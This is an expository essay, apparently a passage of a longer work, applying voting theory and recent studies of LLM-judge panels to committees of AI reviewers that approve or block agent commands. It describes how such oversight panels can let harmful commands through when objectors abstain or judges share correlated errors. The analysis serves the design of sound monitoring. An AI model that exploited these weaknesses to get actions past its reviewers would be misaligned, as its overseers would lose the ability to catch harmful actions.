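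In an example from Heese and Lauermann, the result also depends on which equilibrium a committee reaches, although all its members want the correct verdict and voting is free. Three members vote according to their own judgement. Half of the rest always vote to approve and half always vote to block, so their votes cancel out. A member of the approving bloc affects the result only when two of the three favour approval. If that member's own judgement favours blocking, the four judgements are evenly split, so the member has no reason to switch. The three therefore decide the verdict. If each is right 60% of the time, the committee is right 64.8% of the time, whatever its size. Heese and Lauermann prove that such failures can't occur in a large electorate if every voter has at least a small chance of being a partisan for either side and some chance of being pivotal.

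### When both sides face the same costs

Now suppose that a reviewer's cost is independent of its opinion. If a share *F*(*c*) of each side has a cost of at most *c*, the support functions are 0.6*F*(*c*) and 0.4*F*(*c*). They never cross where anyone votes, and the margin is 0.2 of the votes cast at every such cutoff. With vanishing pivotality, a large committee has only the trivial equilibrium.

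But the few who vote now split between the two sides in about the same proportion as the whole committee. If 10% of each side has zero cost, a committee of 10,000 receives at least 1,000 votes on average, split about 600 to 400. That 200-vote lead is more than six standard deviations from a tie.

The correct side can win even if voting has some cost for everyone. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) studies voters who judge their influence accurately and whose costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls toward zero, but the number of votes grows without limit. If that number stayed bounded, each vote would keep some fixed chance of changing the result, and everyone with a cost below that chance would want to vote. The number of such people grows with the electorate, so the number of votes can't stay bounded.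 When supporters of both sides care equally about winning, the larger side wins with probability approaching one.

The underdog effect narrows the lead without reversing it. With costs evenly spread from 0 to 1, the ratio of expected votes equals the ratio of supporters times the ratio of their chances of being pivotal. In a large electorate this gives

$$\frac{v_A}{v_B}\approx\frac{0.6}{0.4}\sqrt{\frac{v_B}{v_A}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{v_A}{v_B}\approx1.5^{2/3}\approx1.31$$

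where *v* is a side's expected number of votes. A committee that divides 60–40 therefore casts its votes about 57–43. With 10,000 reviewers, about 120 vote and the correct side wins 93% of the time. With a million, about 420 vote and it wins 99.7% of the time.

The next table sets this beside the other committees of 10,000:

| Committee and how reviewers judge their influence | Turnout | Correct side wins |
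|---|---|---|
| Same costs on both sides, accurate | 1.2% | 93% |
| Database committee, accurate | 50% | almost never |
| Database committee, α = 0.5, upper equilibrium | 80% | 51% |
| Database committee, α = 2, upper equilibrium | 90% | nearly always |
| Two-crossing committee, α = 2, above the first crossing | 50% | almost never |

Turnout alone is a poor predictor of whether the verdict is correct. The committee with 1.2% turnout does far better than two committees where half the members vote, because its voters' opinions are representative of the whole committee's. Correctness depends more on whether reviewers on the correct side have higher or lower costs of taking part than those on the wrong side.

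"The same costs" has to take into account how much each side values winning, because participation cost is measured as a share of that value. Krishna and Morgan show that if 10% of the electorate cares more than nine times as much as the other 90%, the 10% win a large election. They consider this a merit of voluntary voting because the result maximizes total welfare. The published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), proves this only under certain conditions on how values, costs and electorate sizes vary, and shows that other outcomes are possible when those conditions don't hold. On a factual question, strong feelings help the committee only if the reviewers who have them are more often right. If 60% of a committee objected to a harmful command and 40% approved it, the command would pass if the approvers cared more than one and a half times as much as the objectors.

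The result also needs some voters whose costs are close to zero. When the lowest cost is well above zero and equal on both sides, Taylor and Yildirim's model leads to a near coin toss. The same problem arises when voters share a goal. In *Voluntary voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) find that costly voting can still elect the correct candidate as the electorate grows without bound. But in a preliminary draft, they find that if everyone has the same fixed cost of voting, the expected number of votes stays finite and the wrong candidate sometimes wins, however large the electorate.

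### Selective turnout in shareholder votes

People who abstain leave no record of their opinion, so it is hard to observe how often the side that leads among voters differs from the side that leads among everyone. Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu (2025), in *Freeriders and Underdogs*, estimate how often this happens in company votes, using about 65,000 proposals at US firms and 98,000 elsewhere. They separate regular voters, such as insiders and investment funds, from discretionary ones, who vote only if it seems worthwhile. Turnout among discretionary voters is 24% in the US and 5% elsewhere.

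The minority's preference prevails on an estimated 14% of US proposals and 11% of non-US proposals. The US figure ranges from 11% for proposals on takeover defences to 26% for management's restructuring proposals. These estimates come from a model used to infer what abstainers wanted, on the assumption that turnout depends on what shareholders want and not on what they privately know.

In the model, lowering the cost of voting can also make the result less representative. When regular voters lean toward the majority's choice, a small cut brings in mostly shareholders who oppose that choice, and the majority's supporters return only after a larger cut. Zachariadis and colleagues estimate that in 83% of US votes, the discretionary shareholders on the majority side abstain entirely. In their simulations, lower costs improve representation on shareholders' governance proposals but worsen it on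 shareholders' proposals about voting rules.

The two-crossing committee follows a similar course for a different reason. When turnout rises from 31% to 44%, the verdict changes from correct to wrong because the reviewers with the next-lowest participation costs are all approvers. The verdict becomes correct again only at much higher turnout, when the remaining objectors vote.

### Which side finds it cheaper to vote in a review

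One can argue for either pattern among reviewers, but only by inference from how review work is organized. Settling the question would require measuring reviewers' costs.

One argument is that objecting usually requires evidence, while approving doesn't. GitHub, where programmers review one another's code, makes reviewers write a comment if they request changes through its programming interface, but not if they approve. An objector must find the fault, explain it and perhaps answer the author's reply. If the proposed action is harmful, the correct side therefore has the higher cost of taking part, as on the database committee.

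If the action is safe, the committee passes it even more readily than it would under full turnout, because approving takes less effort than rejecting and this now helps the correct side instead. The committee's errors are then almost all approvals of harmful actions. Overall accuracy can hide this, since a committee that approves everything is right 95% of the time if 95% of proposed commands are safe.

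The opposite argument is that if skilled reviewers are more often right and also need less effort to check, then the reviewers who find checking easiest will tend to reach the correct verdict. For example, a reviewer who knows the system well may see in seconds that a command deletes customer records, while a less skilled one would need an hour to reach any view.

Suppose that blocking is correct and 60% of reviewers favour it. A third of the objectors and a quarter of the approvers have zero costs, and everyone else's costs are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The support functions are then 0.2 + 0.4*c* and 0.1 + 0.3*c*, so blocking leads at every cutoff. If only the zero-cost reviewers on a committee of 101 vote, there are about 30 votes and the committee blocks the command about 97% of the time. It would do so 98% of the time with full turnout, but only about 86% of the time with 30 reviewers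 chosen at random, because the zero-cost reviewers are more likely to be correct than the rest.

Both effects may occur at once, since a skilled reviewer who spots the fault immediately may still have to write it up. Requiring approvers to justify their verdicts too would reduce the difference in writing effort without removing the advantage of skill.

A company can also check whether abstention is the problem by giving the committee commands known to be harmful, first with voluntary voting and then with mandatory voting. If the share of votes for blocking rises sharply when voting is mandatory, objectors had been abstaining because of the cost. If most reviewers still approve, the majority is wrong about those commands, and higher turnout won't help.

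## Small committees whose members all want the correct verdict

Each reviewer on the database committee wants its own verdict to win. Reviewers may instead all want the committee to reach the correct verdict, even if that means being outvoted. Economists call this common-interest voting. A vote is then worth the accuracy it adds to the committee's verdict, so a reviewer with diligent colleagues has a reason to save its effort.

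### What one more vote adds

In one example, nine reviewers can each stay out or engage, which means checking the proposed action and voting. Those who engage judge independently and are right 70% of the time. A coin flip decides the verdict if the vote is tied or nobody votes. Harmful and safe actions are equally common, a correct verdict is worth 1 to every reviewer, and the cost of engaging is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2.

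The first vote is worth far more than later ones:

| Colleagues who engage | Accuracy without the reviewer | Accuracy with the reviewer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.027 |

The table leaves out odd numbers because a reviewer who joins an odd number of voters does not change the chance of a correct verdict. The new vote can change the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie. This is as likely to help, because the reviewer is right and the wrong side was ahead, as it is to do harm, because the reviewer is wrong and the right side was ahead.

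A vote therefore improves the verdict only if the colleagues' votes are tied, which includes the case where none of them votes. The coin would be right half the time and the reviewer is right 70% of the time, so the gain is 0.2. If each of the eight colleagues engages with probability *x*, the chance of a tie is

$$T(x)=\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{8}{2j}x^{2j}(1-x)^{8-2j}\binom{2j}{j}(0.7\times0.3)^{j}$$

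and engaging is worth 0.2 *T*(*x*).

### Three estimates of influence

A reviewer engages if its cost is no more than 0.2 *T*(*x*). Since costs are evenly spread up to 0.2, the share of reviewers who engage is *T*(*x*). When reviewers estimate their influence correctly, the equilibrium therefore satisfies *x* = *T*(*x*). The tie chance is 0.2545 at *x* = 0.25, slightly above *x*, and 0.2506 at *x* = 0.255, below *x*, so the solution is about 0.2525. If every reviewer overestimates its influence threefold, the condition becomes *x* = 3*T*(*x*), and if every reviewer underestimates it threefold, *x* = *T*(*x*)/3.

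| How reviewers judge their influence | Highest cost paid | Share who engage | Nobody engages | Verdict is correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold underestimate | 0.027 | 13.5% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Correctly | 0.051 | 25% | 7% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Threefold overestimate | 0.092 | 46% | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Everyone engages regardless | 0.200 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Nine reviewers who correctly estimate their influence are barely more accurate than one diligent reviewer, who is right 70% of the time. If they underestimate their influence, they are less accurate than that one reviewer, mainly because nobody checks the action in more than a quarter of cases.

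When reviewers overestimate their influence, they put in more effort, but every reviewer is better off. The average reviewer's net gain, accuracy minus its own cost, rises from 0.716 with correct estimates to 0.774. A reviewer with correct estimates engages too little because it counts only its own benefit from a better verdict and ignores the benefit to its eight colleagues. Counting all nine benefits has the same effect as multiplying its influence by nine. At the best shared cutoff, about 0.16, 80% of reviewers engage and the average net gain is 0.803, slightly more than the 0.801 if everyone engages.

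A company that pays for the effort might weigh the costs and benefits differently, since it benefits only once from a correct verdict, while each of the nine reviewers benefits separately. The threefold overestimate raises accuracy by 7 percentage points and total cost by 0.13. The company therefore gains if it values a correct verdict more than about 1.8 times as much as a single reviewer does.

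### Larger committees

Whether more reviewers would help depends on the lowest costs among them. Michelini, Haret and Grossi (2022), in *Group Wisdom at a Price*, study voters who share a goal and face the same cost of effort. They prove that in equilibrium the number of voters is odd and can't exceed the size at which one more vote stops being worth its cost. If engaging costs every reviewer 0.05, the table of gains allows one, three or five voters, because the fifth vote adds 0.053 but the seventh adds only 0.037. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.837, however large the committee is.

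If the other four members of the committee of nine all voted too, each would gain, because accuracy would rise by 0.064 and voting has a cost of 0.05 per member. But once all nine were voting, any one of them could save 0.05 by dropping out and lose only 0.027 in accuracy. Michelini and colleagues find that accuracy also has a ceiling when some voters care more than others or are more competent. Adding voters whose stakes and competence don't exceed the highest already in the group can't raise that ceiling.

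The ceiling disappears if some reviewers have costs arbitrarily close to zero. With correct estimates and costs spread from 0 to 0.2, a committee of 101 casts about 8 votes and is right 87% of the time, while a committee of 10,001 casts about 36 and is right 99% of the time. This agrees with Krishna and Morgan's result that the correct side wins large elections even when voting is voluntary and costly. In their model, every voter starts with some evidence, and the only cost is that of voting.

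Krishna and Morgan's proof that the number of votes grows without limit needs an extra step because their voters want the correct verdict. A voter who simply wants their own side to win gains from any real chance of being decisive, but a voter who wants the truth gains nothing from a decisive vote if the evidence, taking the tie into account, is evenly balanced. Krishna and Morgan show that this can't happen on both sides at once.

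The guarantee holds however few voters have costs near zero, as long as the range of costs starts at zero. If the range starts higher, the guarantee fails, so Krishna and Morgan recommend reducing the cost of voting rather than making voting compulsory.

The cutoff falls toward zero as the committee grows, as it does in a trivial equilibrium. But Krishna and Morgan assume that a voter's cost is independent of its evidence, which isn't true of the database committee.

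A shared goal could help even there. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers object to a harmful command and 40 object to a safe one, and that only one objector in six has zero cost, while all approvers do. If only zero-cost reviewers vote, the command runs in both cases, because approval wins by about 40 to 10 when it is harmful and about 60 to 7 when it is safe. But if five in six approvers also abstained, the majority would be correct in both cases, with blocking ahead by about 10 to 7 when the command is harmful and approval ahead by about 10 to 7 when it is safe.

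Approvers who want the correct verdict have a reason not to vote. When they all vote, a tie is much more likely if the command is harmful than if it is harmless, so an approver who imagines that its vote is decisive should suspect that approving is a mistake. Approvers who only want to win don't have this reason to abstain.

### Reviewers who see only their neighbours

Reviewers save effort partly because they can see that others are working. Michelini and colleagues therefore also place voters on a network where each sees only what its immediate neighbours are doing. A voter treats itself and those neighbours as the whole group, so it votes if an even number of neighbours vote, provided voting takes little enough effort.

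Suppose 99 reviewers stand in a line, each sees only the colleagues on either side, and taking part costs each of them 0.08. If they could all see one another, at most three would vote and accuracy would be at most 78.4%. In the line, every third reviewer votes. Each voter sees no other voters and believes the verdict depends on it alone, while each abstainer sees one neighbour voting and believes its own vote would add nothing. With 33 votes, the committee is right about 99% of the time. Accuracy also approaches 100% as the group grows if the reviewers are arranged in a ring or in certain kinds of branching tree.

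A star-shaped network has the opposite effect. If everyone can see one central reviewer and nobody else, there is an equilibrium in which only the central reviewer votes. Accuracy then stays at 0.7 for a committee of any size. So hiding colleagues' effort helps only if it leaves many reviewers believing they are needed. Meir and Ghalme regard this as a special case of overestimated influence and suggest that their results might extend to voters with a shared goal, but they don't prove it.

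Voters may search less for facts when their contacts can pass them on. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who search for a fact and share it with their contacts if they find it. With more contacts, each voter can learn from more searchers, but each searcher puts in less effort. The extra searchers matter more for facts that usually turn up quickly, so voters end up better informed, but the lost effort matters more for facts that take sustained work to find, so fewer voters learn them. A hidden fault in a long plan would presumably take sustained work to find.

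### Paying for accuracy

The nine reviewers either engage, and are right 70% of the time, or stay out. In practice, a reviewer can also skim. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, lets each voter choose how accurate to be. Being right with probability ½ + *x* has a cost *C*(*x*), and in the basic model everyone votes. As the electorate grows, each vote is less likely to decide the outcome, so voters choose to be less accurate. Whether the majority is still right depends on how quickly *C*(*x*) rises from *x* = 0.

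The following table assumes that a correct verdict is worth 1 to each voter. The first two rows come from Martinelli, and the third applies the same equations to another cost:

| Cost of being right with probability ½ + *x* | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| *x*² | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| *x*^1.5 | 52% | 51% | 50% |

In the first row, individual accuracy falls from 58% with 101 voters to 53% with 1,001, yet the majority improves. The dividing line is at *x*² for the same reason that the database committee has a threshold between a reliable majority and a coin toss. Near an even split, the chance that a vote matters shrinks like 1/√*n*, and voters increase their accuracy until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit. With a cost of *x*², the marginal cost is 2*x*, so *x* also shrinks like 1/√*n* and the expected lead stays at a fixed number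 of standard deviations.

With a cost of *x*³, the marginal cost is 3*x*². If *x* shrank like 1/√*n*, the marginal cost would shrink like 1/*n* and fall far below the benefit, so voters choose more accuracy than that, and the lead, measured in standard deviations, grows without limit. With a cost of *x*^1.5, the marginal cost at that accuracy would be too high, so voters choose less and the lead shrinks toward zero.

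If even the first bit of accuracy has a positive marginal cost, nobody in a large enough electorate will try to do better than guessing. Suppose the first percentage point costs 0.001, a thousandth of what a correct verdict is worth. In a committee of 65 whose members all guess, each vote has slightly less than a 10% chance of deciding the verdict, so the extra percentage point is worth slightly less than 0.001 and no member acquires it. A reviewer that must read a long record before learning anything useful is in a similar position, because it must do that reading before its accuracy rises above one half.

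One reviewer deciding alone would do better than any of these committees. With a cost of *x*² or *x*³, the reviewer would choose to be certain, because the whole verdict depends on its decision.

Martinelli remarks that voters may enjoy believing that their vote counts for more than it does, and may therefore acquire more information than is in their interest. In his formula for the *x*² case, overestimating one's influence threefold has the same effect as caring three times as much about the verdict, and raises the verdict's limiting accuracy from 74% to 88%. A threefold underestimate lowers it to 60%. An error by a constant factor changes accuracy in an electorate of any size, whereas on the database committee only an error that grows with the committee can keep objectors voting when voting is costly.

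### Voting against one's own evidence

So far, a reviewer with a decisive vote has always done best to vote for the verdict it believes in. This holds for the nine reviewers because they are equally accurate on harmful and safe actions, so a tie among the others gives no hint about which kind of action they face. In general, a tie can be evidence for one verdict, and Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that it may then be irrational for everyone to vote sincerely, even if they all want the same thing. The juror who votes to acquit a defendant she believes guilty is one example.

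An example adapted from Krishna and Morgan illustrates the problem. Each of nine reviewers has a 75% chance of finding signs of danger if a command is harmful, and a 60% chance of finding signs of safety if it is harmless. All nine must vote, and eight of them vote sincerely. The ninth has found signs of danger, which are 1.9 times as likely if the command is harmful. But its vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, and such a split is 2.7 times as likely if the command is harmless. The ninth reviewer should therefore vote to approve, despite the signs of danger it found.

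In a committee of five, the same reviewer should vote to block, because a two–two split among the other four is only 1.6 times as likely when the command is harmless as when it is harmful. In a committee of 101, an even split among the other 100 is about 230,000 times as likely when the command is harmless, so the reviewer's own evidence hardly matters.

If everyone reasoned this way and voted to approve, the votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, some voters follow their evidence and others vote against it. Krishna and Morgan note that large compulsory votes can still reach the correct verdict when people behave this way, but they find the behaviour implausible because it requires people to vote partly at random and some would rather not vote at all.

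Letting people abstain removes the conflict. In Krishna and Morgan's model of voluntary voting, everyone who votes does so sincerely, and those with the less informative kind of evidence are less likely to vote. With the 75% and 60% figures, signs of danger are the weaker evidence, because 40% of reviewers find them even in a harmless command. In a large committee, reviewers who find signs of danger vote at about 72% of the rate of those who find signs of safety. This changes the correct side's share of the votes from 75% to about 68% if the command is harmful, and from 60% to about 67% if it is harmless.

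Allowing abstention can noticeably help small groups. In an example from Krishna and Morgan, voting is free and the evidence is right 90% of the time in one direction and 60% in the other. Committees of 5 to 15 members are then about 3% more likely to reach the correct verdict than under compulsory voting.

### The swing voter's curse

A reviewer may also abstain because it doubts its own judgement. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that uninformed voters can prefer to abstain even when voting is free and they strongly believe one option is better.

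Their example also applies to a review committee. Suppose that 90% of similar commands are safe, that at least one reviewer knows for certain whether this one is, and that the others know only the 90% figure. If the uninformed reviewers all vote to approve, one of their votes can change the verdict only if someone votes to block. The informed reviewers do that only when the command is harmful, so an uninformed vote to approve matters only when it is a mistake. If the uninformed reviewers all vote to block, one of their votes matters only when the command is safe, so each would rather approve. If they abstain, the informed reviewers decide the verdict.

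The harm from voting can be large even if the weaker reviewers beat chance. An expert who is right 95% of the time judges better alone than in a committee with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The committee's majority is right only 82% of the time, because the two colleagues can outvote the expert.

A greater sense of influence does not remove this reason for abstaining. The value of a vote is the chance that it is decisive multiplied by the gain in accuracy when it is. That gain is positive for the nine reviewers, so tripling the perceived chance makes voting more attractive to them, but it is negative for an uninformed reviewer, so tripling the perceived chance triples the expected damage. Meir and Ghalme also remark, without proving it, that feeling more pivotal would be unlikely to help, because the problem is voters' beliefs about their competence. A capable reviewer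 that abstains out of unjustified doubt needs better information about its own accuracy.

People seem to understand the curse fairly well. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports that participants adjusted their votes as if they were aware of it, though not fully. Turnout and the quality of decisions still came close to the predictions.

The prediction that uninformed voters abstain depends on how knowledge is distributed. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, voters know either everything or nothing. *Information and Voting* (McMurray, 2009) gives an example in which 2% of voters are right 99% of the time and the rest are right 51% of the time. Everyone votes in this example, because the many slightly informed votes together do more good than harm. If expertise varies continuously, some people vote and others abstain, and in many of McMurray's examples each group is close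 to half the electorate, regardless of the electorate's size.

In McMurray's model, whether a voter should vote depends on how its accuracy compares with that of the others. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time should vote if its colleagues are equally accurate and voting is free, but may do better to abstain if most of them are experts. To decide well, it needs to know its colleagues' accuracy as well as its own.

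## Correlated errors in panels of AI judges

If all 101 reviewers on the database committee vote and their errors are independent, they block the command 98% of the time. But reviewers that read the same plan or learned from similar training data may miss the same danger, and then the verdict can be unreliable even if everyone votes.

Suppose reviewers are still right 60% of the time on average, but one harmful command in five looks routine. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of objecting to a routine-looking command and a 70% chance of objecting to one of the other harmful commands. A committee of 101 blocks almost none of the routine-looking commands and nearly all of the others, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding reviewers can't raise that figure.

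A large committee can do worse than one of its members. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on half of all commands and 45% of the time on the rest, a single reviewer is right 67.5% of the time. A very large committee gets nearly every command in the easier half right and nearly every one in the harder half wrong, so its accuracy is about 50%.

### Effective votes

Effective votes are the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For *k* judges,

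$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. Two judges who are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 items would share about 90 errors by chance. If φ is 0.39, they share about 172.

The formula comes from scoring each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If that score has variance σ², the average score of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*, and the average score of *k* correlated judges has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the number of effective votes.

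As the number of judges *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ. A panel of any size therefore has at most 10 effective votes if φ is 0.1, and at most about 2.6 if φ is 0.39.

The number of effective votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies. A low number is a reason for concern, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. In the example with routine-looking commands, φ is 1/6 and the ceiling is six effective votes. Six independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time would reach the correct verdict 68% of the time, while the large committee is right 80% of the time. In the example with an easier and a harder half, the ceiling is 4.3 effective votes. A majority of that many independent votes would be right 75% to 80% of the time, but the large committee is right only half the time.

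### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of this kind. The nine judges were language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and added 1,000 from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

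| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel is right | Prediction if judges erred independently | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

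Some questions are harder than others, which makes judges' errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them and estimating each judge's mistakes separately within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the gap on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. The unexplained part still includes the effect of any items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

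Choosing models from different developers reduced the average error correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

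More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which chose weights from the correlations themselves, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

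These results are a limited guide to how a review committee would perform. The judges classified short texts, and the "correct" label was sometimes only the most popular of several that people defended. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the official answer. Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, since the panel had just 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are also old, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review. Finally, identifying the best single judge requires already having the answer key.

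In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation but a more useful panel. They asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether product descriptions supported claims such as that a laptop stand is silver. The errors of these 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority was right 95% of the time, more often than any single judge. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

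The 95% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with the label's original source, which happened for 89% of the products. An expert overturned 3% of the labels in a sample of 400 such cases.

Whether a panel beats its best member thus varies from task to task, even when the number of effective votes is about the same. Judges may share errors partly because they all read the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges given the same written criterion may all choose the answer its text most clearly points to, and so all be wrong when the correct label is different.

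### When agreement is good evidence

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a more favourable result for panels. Four models from different families each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the panel was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a majority vote over 32 answers from one of the models.

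Unanimous answers were highly reliable in some subjects and not in others:

| Problems | Panel is right overall | Panel is unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% |
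| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% |

The two perfect scores come from only 16 problems. About 23% of the unanimous answers on GPQA and 30% of those on MMLU-Pro were wrong, and no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were actually correct but in an unexpected format, and the other four came from habits the models shared. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram.

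Liu's panel did well even though its errors were more strongly correlated than those of Kohli's judges. The correlation (φ) averaged 0.47 across families, which caps the number of effective votes at about 2.1. But φ depends only on whether models are wrong together, not on whether they give the same wrong answer, and wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ. If two models are right and two give different wrong answers, the correct answer still wins.

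Votes to approve or block can't scatter like this, because there is only one wrong verdict. In Liu's model of a panel, the chance that all *M* members agree on a wrong answer is

$$s^{M}\times\Pr(\text{all }M\text{ are wrong})$$

where *s* is the chance that a wrong member gives the most common wrong answer. Take four members who are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47. In this model, all four are wrong 11% of the time, compared with 0.8% if they erred independently. If *s* is one half, they agree on the same wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. With two verdicts, *s* is 1, so they agree on the wrong one 11% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then right 81% of the time, where independent errors would make it 97%.

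For a committee that guards against harmful actions, the dangerous error is when several members miss the same problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies this failure in panels that check facts without consulting sources, where several judges may accept the same false claim. It sends the riskiest accepted claims to be checked again, this time against evidence.

### Repeated votes by one judge

A developer can also ask one judge the same question several times, which removes some of the randomness in its answers but not the mistakes it makes consistently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts from the same judge 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 votes to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which can be wrong.

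*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated votes by AI judges with human labels. The judges read long records of AI agents working on code and decided whether the agent had met a specific written criterion, or rubric, such as a rule about using a tool. This is closer to the database committee's task than Kohli's short texts are. Five of the six models gained 0.6 to 4 points from nine votes instead of one, and most of the improvement came with the first three to five votes.

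The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points. Peng and colleagues divided its rubrics by how often it was right in nine attempts. On about 80% of them it was right more than half the time, and voting brought its accuracy there close to 100%. On the other fifth, voting locked in the wrong answer:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

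The result at nine votes had to be zero because the researchers used the same nine attempts to sort the rubrics. The decline before that matches the jury formula's prediction for a voter who does worse than chance. The breakdown covers one model and about 170 rubrics, so the share of items on which a judge does worse than chance could differ considerably for other judges.

A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell from the votes whether the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a judge that is right 30% of the time on an item produces the same pattern of splits as one that is right 70% of the time. The only difference is which side gets more votes.

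Votes from different models may help more than repeated votes from one model. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 21% on average in the coding task and 16% on research reports. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, and each model erred on about a tenth of the items, the correlation is around 0.2. The ceiling would then be about five effective votes, roughly twice Kohli's figure.

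### Who votes matters more than how many

At Kohli's average correlation, one judge supplies 1 effective vote, five supply 1.96 and nine supply 2.18. A panel of 101 would supply about 2.5, and would lose only about 0.04 effective votes if half its members abstained at random. Turnout beyond the first five or so judges therefore adds little independent information.

The choice of judges matters more. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised its accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 73.3%, and removing any one of six of the nine judges would have raised it at least somewhat. In Liu's panel, removing either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi-K2.5 lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 50%, while removing either of the other two judges raised it to 77%, though the test had only 30 problems. If the cost of taking part keeps away reviewers who notice what the others miss, extra votes from the others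 can't make up for their absence.

Correlation also weakens the main result on overestimated influence. Meir and Ghalme don't consider correlated votes, but their equilibria depend only on the expected turnout and margin, so correlation doesn't change the equilibria. It does change how much the actual vote can differ from the expected one.

Suppose the correlation between reviewers' votes is just 0.01. The share of reviewers who object then varies by about 5 percentage points from one harmful command to the next, however large the committee is. At the upper equilibrium with 10,000 reviewers and α = 1, blocking expects 50.9% of the votes cast, so a swing of that size easily reverses the result. If the swings follow a normal distribution, the committee blocks the command this often:

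| Committee | Blocking's expected share of votes | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, everyone votes | 60% | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 10,000, α = 1 | 50.9% | 94% | 57% |
| 10,000, α = 2 | 55.7% | nearly 100% | 87% |
| 1,000,000, α = 2 | 52.0% | nearly 100% | 66% |

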